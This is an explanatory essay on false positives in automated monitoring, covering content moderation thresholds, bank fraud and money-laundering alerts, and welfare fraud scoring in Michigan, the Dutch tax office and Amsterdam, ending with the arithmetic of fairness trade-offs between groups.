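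Appeals Centre Europe's cases suggest that platforms moderating severe content wrongly remove some of it and wrongly leave some up. Under rules on violence and crime, the centre overturned 12 of the 20 removals it reviewed and 138 of the 183 decisions to leave content up. These were disputed cases, so the rates do not apply to moderation in general. A lower threshold for removal would have prevented only the failures to remove content, and would have made wrongful removals more common.

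Lowering a monitor's threshold flags more harmless speech in languages it handles less well. If Qwen3Guard's scores for veiled hate and for harmless look-alikes followed bell curves with the same spread, catching 90% of the veiled hate in Sabadin and colleagues' test would require flagging about 45% of the look-alikes in English and about 83% in Arabic. Using the same target for severe harm in both languages would therefore silence Arabic speakers far more often.

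A low threshold does less damage if someone who knows the dialect reviews each flagged post before the platform acts on it. In November 2024 Meta began routing Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect, mainly to improve its decisions on severe content. Meta expects fewer errors, but its update gives no error rates from before or after the change.

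## Payment fraud and money laundering: many alerts, few criminals

Content classifiers judge every post by the same standard, whoever wrote it. A bank can instead use years of records about a customer to check whether a payment is unusual for that person. This prevents false alerts about people with steady but uncommon habits. It helps less when a customer's life has just changed, and new customers have no history to compare with.

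### How a bank scores a card payment

In the EU, online payments normally require *strong customer authentication*, meaning two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment company may skip this step for a low-risk payment. It must judge the risk by combining the customer's spending pattern with the payment history of all its users and, in some cases, the locations of the payer and the payee. Any one of six warning signs rules out the exemption, including abnormal spending, an abnormal location and a payee in a high-risk place. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, expects companies to check for all six as far as they can.

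The rule uses two kinds of baseline. An *individual baseline* compares a payment with the same customer's earlier ones, for example by counting standard deviations from their average. A €200 payment scores 8 for a customer whose payments average €40 with a standard deviation of €20, but 0.5 for one whose payments average €150 with a standard deviation of €100. A *population baseline* uses the average and standard deviation of all customers' payments, so it gives both payments the same score.

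Real systems use many features besides the amount. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes a system that records whether a payment falls within the customer's usual hours. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) mentions the time since the last payment, and payments made at almost the same time in distant places.

A trip abroad changes several of these features at once: the country, the currency, the shops and often the hour. The population baseline also makes the traveller's payments look suspicious. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reported that fraud was about 24 times more likely in cross-border card payments than in domestic ones. But fraud is so rare that most foreign payments are still legitimate. The Paypers put it at 0.015% of payments with European cards in the first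 half of 2023, and even 24 times that rate would be only 0.36%.

A new job can have a similar effect. Suppose a nurse moves to night shifts and starts buying food at 3 a.m. At first these payments are unusual against both her own baseline and the population's. After a few months they are normal for her but still unusual for the population. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) found higher fraud rates late at night in its data and used the hour as a feature. The paper is about payments by AI agents, which can shop at any hour and from any merchant, so a customer who starts using one may look like the victim of a stolen card.

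Remittances, money that migrants send to their families, are often regular, so a monitor that uses an individual baseline should soon treat them as normal. But under the EU rule, a payee in a high-risk location is a warning sign no matter how often the customer has paid that person before. Under other exemptions, a company may still skip the identity check for payees on a list the customer has approved, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee.

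### Fewer false alarms from a card's history

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues tested how much a card's history helps predict fraud. The Spanish bank BBVA gave them data on about 900 million transactions made with 7 million cards over roughly three years. The bank's existing system probably scored each payment without using the card's history.

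The researchers generated features automatically by chaining simple operations. For example, one operation takes the hour of each past payment and another averages the results, which gives the time of day when the card is typically used. Other operations count the different merchants, countries and currencies the card has been used with. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to predict fraud from 236 features.

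They compared the systems on 1.852 million payments, with thresholds meant to catch about 89% of the fraud.

| System | False positives | Frauds missed | Estimated cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €445,000 |
| New system, ordinary threshold | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,000 |
| New system, threshold weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,000 |

The paper's headline result, a 54% reduction in false positives, is in the last row. With the ordinary threshold the reduction was 81%, but the system missed more of the expensive frauds. Wedge and colleagues therefore multiplied each payment's estimated probability of fraud by its amount. A €2,000 payment with a 2% chance of being fraud then scores 40, while a €50 payment with a 50% chance scores 25. This saved the bank money but caused about 80,000 more false alarms, and it shifted suspicion towards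 honest people who make large payments.

The estimated cost of a false alarm, about €1.40, includes only the fees the bank loses when a sale falls through. It excludes the cost to the customer, which would be higher than that for someone stranded at a petrol station.

The test payments also came only from cards with at least one fraud on record. About 2.3% of the test payments were fraudulent, compared with roughly one payment in 7,400 in the full data. About 22% of the last system's alarms on the test payments were real. If its error rates were the same across all the bank's payments, only about one alarm in 600 would be real by the precision formula, so the bank would need a much stricter threshold. The improvement over the old system is still good evidence that history helps, but the paper did not compare groups of customers, so it is unclear who benefited.

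The bank could wait 35 days between recalculations of the card histories without losing precision, although the new system then saved it about €67,000 less. But with such infrequent updates, a customer who moved abroad three weeks ago could still have her payments compared with her spending before the move.

### Honest older applicants

Evidence on groups comes from a different decision, whether to let somebody open an account. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six collections of a million artificial applications each. A generative model produced them from real online applications to a large bank. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection.

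They trained 100 models on each dataset, using the first six months of applications for training and the last two for testing. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 5%, which banks often require, and compared applicants over 50 with younger ones. On the basic dataset, the models that caught the most fraud wrongly flagged honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones. Since 23% of applicants were over 50, this implies false-positive rates of roughly 11% for older applicants and 3% for younger ones. This bank rejected flagged applications.

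The older group's smaller size doesn't seem to be the main cause of the unfairness. In one variant of the dataset, Jesus and colleagues shrank the group to 10% of applicants but gave both groups the same fraud rate, and many models became fairer. In the basic dataset, applications in older people's names were twice as likely to be fraudulent. They suggest that criminals impersonate older people because banks offer older people more credit. If so, honest older applicants are wrongly flagged more often because criminals impersonate people their age.

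Two other variants changed the pattern of fraud between training and testing:

- In one, the groups had very different fraud rates during training and equal rates afterwards. The models caught less fraud than when the difference persisted.
- In the other, extra features made fraud easier to spot in one group, then stopped working, as happens when criminals learn to avoid detection. Detection fell much more sharply, and the models became no fairer.

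The models that did best on the basic dataset were often not the best on these two, and several others combined accuracy and fairness better. A bank that picks the most accurate model on last year's data may therefore get one that is neither the most accurate nor the fairest this year.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the data are artificial and the shifts were designed to be difficult. A model trained and tested on the real applications caught 75% of the fraud at the 5% threshold, while one trained and tested on the artificial applications caught 56%. The models were also not designed to be fair.

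### What a blocked payment never reveals

A bank usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment because the victim complains, but it may never learn that it blocked an honest one. It may also never learn that it rejected an honest application, because it can't see how the account would have been used. Banks still often label rejected applications as fraud when they train their next model.

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice with over 500,000 real applications whose outcomes they knew. They trained a model, labelled every application it flagged as fraud, trained the next model on the relabelled data, and repeated the process through four rounds. The actual false-positive rate rose about threefold, and for older applicants it went from 8% to 30%, although the bank's own figures would have shown the overall rate staying at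 5%.

The bank cannot see the increase because honest applicants rejected by the first model are labelled as fraud in the second model's training data. The second model learns to reject similar people, and the bank counts those rejections as correct. The gap between older and younger applicants still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold, because the bank would have set those thresholds using the same false labels. Discarding older training data brought the bank's figures closer to the truth but seemed to widen the gap between the age groups.

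*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the usual remedy, a control group of payments that the company approves whatever their score. Suppose a bank approves one in every 100 flagged payments at random. If 80 of the first 100 it lets through prove honest, about 80% of its flags are false. The bank has to let some fraud through to learn this, and it would need a far larger control group to measure the rate of false flags for a small minority of customers.

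### Nine reports from 7,000 alerts

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Unlike payment fraud, it seldom has a victim who spots it on a bank statement, so banks learn even less about their mistakes. In the United States, monitoring software or an employee raises an alert, an investigator reviews it, and the bank files a *suspicious activity report* with the government if the suspicion remains.

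Researchers and vendors often repeat that more than 90% of these alerts are false. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes* gives 90% to 95%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says the figure can exceed 98%. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of one bank, takes "over 90%" from an earlier paper. Researchers copy such figures from one paper to the next, and few readers see what was originally counted.

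Two sources give actual counts. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, studied 11 banks and reported in 2020 that one small bank had reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year. Sixty of these led to an investigation and nine, about 0.1% of the alerts, led to a report. The GAO warned that its sample did not represent banks in general. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 large banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, about 4% as many. This count supports the common claim, though the institute represents banks that would like lighter rules.

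In these counts, a "false" alert is one that did not lead to a report. Whether a bank files a report does not prove whether the customer committed a crime. At the large banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The GAO estimated that 72% of investigators at six federal agencies had used reports that banks file under these rules.

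The percentages are also shares of alerts, not of customers. Suppose a bank with a million customers gets 10,000 alerts in a year, all about 4,000 people, and files 400 reports. Then 96% of its alerts are false, but 99.6% of its customers never set one off, and the false-positive rate per customer is below 0.4%. The customers who are flagged, however, average two and a half alerts each.

Some of these people handle a lot of cash. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay below that limit is a crime called structuring. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at banks that recorded the type of alert. A market trader who honestly takes in $9,000 every week could look much the same as someone who splits a larger sum. Software that compares the trader with his own past or with similar businesses might not flag him,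 but it costs more. One small bank in the GAO's study paid about $7,200 a year for software with fixed rules, while a larger one paid about $33,000 for software that made such comparisons.

Another way to reduce the work is to have a second model sort the alerts. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), such a model removed 80% of the false positives in one bank's data while keeping over 90% of the true ones. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model halved manual reviews but detected only 80% of suspicious cases. If 96% of alerts were false, and a model removed 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, 84% of the remaining alerts would still be false. The bank in the 2022 case study closes its lowest-scoring alerts automatically, and a separate team checks those closures.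 Without such a team, a bank would not learn whether any of the closed alerts were true, just as some banks never learn what became of the applicants they rejected.

### Who loses an account

A false money-laundering alert does not affect most customers, because an investigator closes it and they never hear of it. But a few lose their accounts. It is hard to receive wages or pay rent without an account, so closing one by mistake can do as much damage as a wrong decision by a welfare fraud system.

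Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began collecting data on account closures in 2023, after concerns that banks were dropping customers for their political views. According to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report*, firms closed up to 3.4% of personal accounts and 6.9% of business accounts in a year, excluding extreme values. These are not error rates, because many of the accounts were inactive and others may have been involved in crime.

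The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found no evidence of closures for political views. It did find that some customers had trouble getting or keeping accounts:

- charities, which struggled with requests for information and with forms that had no place for roles such as treasurer;
- people without common forms of identification, such as a utility bill with their address;
- people with learning disabilities, whom some firms wrongly assumed to be incapable of managing an account;
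- members of groups that firms considered risky in general.

Only the last of these resembles a high anomaly score. The others had more to do with paperwork and assumptions, so a better fraud model would not help them much.

ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018) reported that an estimated 80% of banks near the south-western border of the United States had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns. RegReport (2018) gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Customers near the border are more likely to run cash-heavy businesses, and the area has a high risk of money laundering. A bank that closed one account counts the same in this figure as one that closed a thousand, so the number of honest customers affected could be small or large.

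There is little evidence about which demographic groups are most affected. The FCA learned about vulnerable customers mostly from charities and consumer groups, and many firms could not tell it how many customers in a given line of business had lost accounts. Firms also recorded the reason for many decisions as "other". Migrants who send money home plausibly get more false alerts, given how the scores work, but testing this would require false-positive rates by nationality or migrant status. Banks routinely record age, which made the age comparisons possible.

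### From an extra check to a closed account

A bank that suspects a payment can ask for another proof of identity, delay the payment while somebody investigates, decline it or, at the extreme, close the account. The number of false positives that is acceptable depends on which of these the bank does.

Suppose that 0.015% of payments are fraudulent, the European rate in early 2023, and that each fraud costs €150. A million payments then include 150 frauds. If a monitor catches 90% of them and the bank stops every fraud caught, it saves about €20,000. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor also flags about 50,000 honest payments, so only one alarm in 370 is real. If the bank responds with an extra identity check that costs an honest customer 20 cents' worth of time and annoyance, the false alarms cost €10,000 and the monitor is worth having. If the bank declines the payments instead,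 at a cost to customers of €10 each, the false alarms cost €500,000.

More generally, if $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate, $L$ the loss from a fraud and $h$ the harm from a false alarm, a response does more good than harm as long as the false-positive rate $f$ satisfies

$$f < \frac{b\,d\,L}{(1-b)\,h}.$$

The table applies this to all four responses. The amounts of harm are invented.

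| Response | Harm to an honest customer | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | €0.20 | 10% | Whether the customer passes, and whether anyone later reports fraud |
| Delay | €2 | 1% | What the customer or an investigator can confirm in the meantime |
| Declined payment | €10 | 0.2% | Often nothing, unless the customer complains |
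| Closed account | €1,000 | 0.002% | Little, because there are no further payments to observe |

Closing a criminal's account can prevent much more than one €150 fraud, so the true limit for closures could be higher. The FCA similarly distinguishes between suspending an account, which a bank can reverse, and closing it. A suspension can still do serious harm if it cuts people off from their money, and the FCA expects firms to investigate within a reasonable time.

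The limits also depend on whose harm the bank counts. If it counted only its own loss of about €1.40 per false positive, as in BBVA's test, it would accept a false-positive rate of about 1.5% for declined payments, seven times the limit in the table.

Identity checks seem to stop a lot of fraud. In Cyprus, 0.006% of card payments with strong authentication were fraudulent in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.018% of those without it. The checks may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of payments differ in other ways. For example, shops outside Europe often don't ask for authentication. The ECB (2025) also found that strong authentication remains effective against the frauds it was designed for, but criminals are adapting and newer types of fraud are growing. Authentication does little to stop a criminal who persuades the customer to approve the payment.

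An extra check also costs little only when the customer can pass it. A traveller whose phone doesn't work abroad never receives the code, so her payment is declined. If 2% of the honest customers checked cannot pass, and each failure costs €10, failures add 20 cents to the average cost of a check. That doubles the cost, from 20 to 40 cents, and halves the acceptable false-positive rate, from 10% to 5%. A bank can avoid much of this by offering a second way to confirm a payment, such as a card reader that works without a phone signal.

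## Welfare fraud scores: Michigan, the Dutch tax office and Amsterdam

A bank can often settle a suspicion by sending the customer a code, but a welfare agency that suspects a claim may withhold somebody's only income or demand back money they have already spent. Michigan's unemployment agency let software issue findings of fraud based on mismatched records. The Dutch tax office used a risk score to choose which families to check, then punished small mistakes severely. Amsterdam knew about such failures and tried hard to build a fair model, but it still went wrong in live use.

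### Michigan: from a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan launched its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how it worked:

1. The software compared the wages that employers reported with what people claiming unemployment benefit had declared.
2. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
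3. If no reply came in time, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was not deliberate.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money, and later took tax refunds and part of people's wages.

None of these steps could establish whether somebody had meant to deceive the agency, and the first was also unreliable. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same case, MiDAS averaged a person's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income after that. The formula gives her $500 a week throughout, so she seems to have hidden earnings for eight weeks. Many people who claim unemployment benefit lose their jobs partway through a quarter, as she did.

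The questionnaire could also arrive long after a person had stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it found that she had committed fraud because she had not replied. It asked her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. Honest people who have stopped claiming may well ignore such messages, and the form didn't warn them that not replying would count against them. A consultancy had recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions, but it had also urged the agency to make its staff less reluctant to find fraud.

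### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 cases flagged for fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a first review of 22,427 of them found 93% were wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that the computer had passed to an investigator.

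Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong. This is the share of accusations that were false, not the false-positive rate. Investigators were wrong less often than the software, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, and staff could apply the same decision rules as the software.

In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than these figures suggest. But a finding of fraud added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment to the repayment required for an honest mistake, so someone overpaid by $1,000 could owe up to $5,000. The agency's head told the Associated Press that she could not lower the penalties because they were set in law. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

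Others owed nothing. The agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 and seized his tax refund before it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits. He became the lead plaintiff in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), in which the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed to settle for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

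About 3,200 people shared the settlement money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), although the agency's review had covered 49,910. The number was smaller partly because a 2019 ruling limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). The agency had separately promised refunds of more than $20.8 million.

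A federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, achieved less. An appeals court granted two of the agency's supervisors immunity because the four remaining plaintiffs had all received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. Before the ruling, Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later banned findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

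### The Dutch tax office: who was checked and what they had to repay

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. The official findings describe a risk model, a discriminatory use of nationality and extremely strict repayment rules, though people often describe the affair as only the story of an algorithm.

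The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, explained the model in a letter to parliament. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored claims for childcare and rent benefit from 0 to 1 every month. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without seeing the score or the reason for it. During a check, the tax office held back the new benefit or the increase, sometimes for months.

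Staff checked about 79,000 people this way between 2014 and 2019, according to a letter by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. This over-representation does not measure the error rate, and it could partly reflect the fact that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits. But the junior minister had acknowledged in the 2021 letter that she could not rule out bias.

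The model raised the score if the claimant did not have Dutch nationality. The office had included this feature partly because a gang had fraudulently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in claims by foreigners. Lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself to get a claim selected. The office dropped the feature from the childcare model in October 2018, but another feature, the age of a person's citizen number, still indicated how long they had lived in the country.

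In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office also used nationality in investigations of organised fraud, which the authority judged unlawful and discriminatory too. Nationality could therefore count against a parent even if the model had not selected her.

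Until the end of 2019, the repayment rules allowed staff to stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The 2021 letter conceded that a small mistake could have large consequences.

Official inquiries criticised all of this. The national ombudsman found the tax office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an advisory committee concluded that the office had deliberately crossed the limits of proper enforcement. None of the inquiries estimated what share of the harm each cause produced, and this may be impossible because the causes multiply each other's effects. The model and the use of nationality affected the false-positive burden by changing who was checked and how often, while the rules affected how much harm each check did.

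If the tax office had reclaimed only the amount of each mistake, most wrongly selected parents would have faced a delay and perhaps a small bill. If it had kept the harsh rules but checked people at random, it would still have ruined families, though fewer of them would have been poor or foreign. So the harm seems to have been severe mostly because of the rules, and unequal in large part because of how the office chose whom to check.

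The model's training examples also came from the office's own checks. At first these were claims staff had already examined, and later they were claims the model had selected and some chosen at random. This was better than the banks' practice of counting every rejected application as fraud, because staff examined the claims. As they found more correct claims by foreigners, the model gave nationality less weight. But the office sometimes wrongly reduced a benefit because parents had not sent a document, or because it had failed to record one properly. If such a case became an example of an incorrect claim, the model would learn to select families who have trouble with paperwork.

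Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) concluded that another Dutch system, for student grants, was more likely to flag students from racialised groups and those in vocational education as "high risk".

### Amsterdam's first model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer applications to investigators, and a larger share of those to contain errors.

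Amsterdam gave journalists its code and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved. This openness was unusual. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

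Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up contributions from the features so that staff can see what raised a score. A score above 0.56 made an application "investigation-worthy".

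Testing showed that leaving out nationality had not made the model neutral. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
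| Flags that were correct (precision) | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The false-positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but the share of all applicants wrongly flagged was only about 30% higher, and flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be correct. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That share was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women.

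The table also implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in these data were worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so the absolute rates don't reliably show how often the model would have flagged ordinary applicants.

### Labels from past investigations

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation-worthy". The city acknowledged that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged foreigners more harshly, the model could have learned the same bias.

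When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, while the model trained on past investigations was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners and men.

Past investigations can produce such a reversal even if every label is correct. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in each. Caseworkers are quick to suspect group A, so they investigate 150 of its members and find 60 faults. They investigate group B only on strong evidence, and find 60 faults in 100 investigations. They have wrongly investigated 90 people in group A and 40 in group B. But in the records, 40% of the investigated members of group A were at fault, compared with 60% in group B. A model trained on these records will learn to treat traits typical of group B as signs of a faulty application, although both groups have the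 same fault rate.

This may or may not have happened in Amsterdam. In general, an application that nobody investigated has no label, so the training data depend on whom caseworkers suspected as well as on who was at fault. Investigating a random sample of applications would fix this, but it would subject more honest people to investigation, which the city wanted to avoid.

### Reweighting the training data

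The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for the other cases.

A standard formula for such weights, for a person in group $g$ with label $y$, is

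$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western people and 60 of the non-Western people are labelled investigation-worthy. Each investigation-worthy Western case gets a weight of 1.25 and each non-Western one about 0.83, so both groups count as having 50. The model then can't become more accurate just by predicting who is non-Western.

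The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct other biases, and the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men. Full-time parents were already wrongly flagged at a higher rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for.

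Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of such effects. He argued that a model that treats migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each division makes the groups smaller, so the errors become harder to detect.

### The live pilot

Amsterdam tried the model on real applicants in 2023, processing nearly 1,600 applications over about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

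Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how many ordinary applicants would. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap between men and women may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a gap of 22% or more would appear nearly one time in five even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A longer pilot could have settled this, but it would have led to more needless investigations.

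A change in the population is another possibility. Reweighting balances the groups in one set of past cases, but they may not stay balanced when the applicants change. Suppose two harmless circumstances cause all the wrong flags: an earlier period on welfare and a large number of past addresses. In the test year, 10% of Western applicants have the first and 4% the second, while for non-Western applicants the figures are reversed. The model wrongly flags 14% of each group, so it looks fair.

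The next year, a factory closes and more former recipients return to welfare, so the first figure for Western applicants rises from 10% to 16%. The model now wrongly flags 20% of them and still 14% of the others. The model hasn't changed, but the two imbalances no longer cancel out. An operator who looked only at the overall fairness figure in the test year would have had no warning. Checking which features caused each group's wrong flags might have shown how fragile the balance was.

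The model's defenders could not easily show that it was still better than the old process. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, however, a human reviewed the same applications. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

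*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the public register of algorithms, lists Smart Check as out of use. The September 2025 version still describes the model as more even-handed and more effective than staff, as the tests before the pilot had suggested.

### The recipients' objections and the developers' reply

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. After city staff presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council's criticism led them to remove some features, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it believed affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

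The arithmetic partly supports the council. If 3% of Dutch applicants were at fault and the first model's error rates held, only about one in 20 of its flags on Dutch applicants would be correct. This makes the model look worse than it was, because it was meant to detect mistakes of any kind, not only fraud. But even if 7% were at fault, only slightly more than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

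The people the model was meant to score might not have trusted a better one. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that even a right of appeal would only slightly raise benefit recipients' trust in AI.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have approved the project. He accepted that the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. According to the city's analysis, caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the groups that fared worse in the pilot.

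Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the constant demand for documents instead. Berkers's objection still matters when choosing between a model and human decision-makers, because cancelling a biased model does not by itself make decisions fairer. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

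## Setting thresholds when groups differ

Amsterdam judged its welfare model by the share of all applicants it wrongly flagged, and reweighted the data until that share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. Another measure of fairness would have required different weights. An operator who wants to treat groups alike could aim for any of three goals:

- *Equal false-positive rates*: harmless people have the same chance of a wrong flag, whatever their group.
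- *Equal precision*: a flag is equally likely to be right in every group.
- *Equal detection rates*: the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in every group.

If misbehaviour is more common in one group than in another, a monitor that sometimes raises false alarms cannot meet all three.

### Why the goals conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with one equation. Take $N$ cases from a single group. Let $p$ be the group's base rate, TPR the detection rate (or true-positive rate), PPV the precision (or positive predictive value) and FPR the false-positive rate. The monitor correctly flags $N \times p \times \text{TPR}$ cases, and for every correct flag it makes $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $N(1-p)$ harmless cases gives

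$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

If a monitor has a precision of 50% and detects 80% of misbehaviour in two groups, its false-positive rate must be about 0.08% in a group with a base rate of 0.1% and about 0.81% in a group with a base rate of 1%. Harmless members of the second group are about ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the monitor's precision and detection rate are the same for both groups.

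The operator can close this gap only by giving up another goal. Raising the lower rate to 0.81% would reduce precision in that group from 50% to 9%. Lowering the higher rate to 0.08% would reduce detection in that group from 80% to 8% while keeping precision at 50%.

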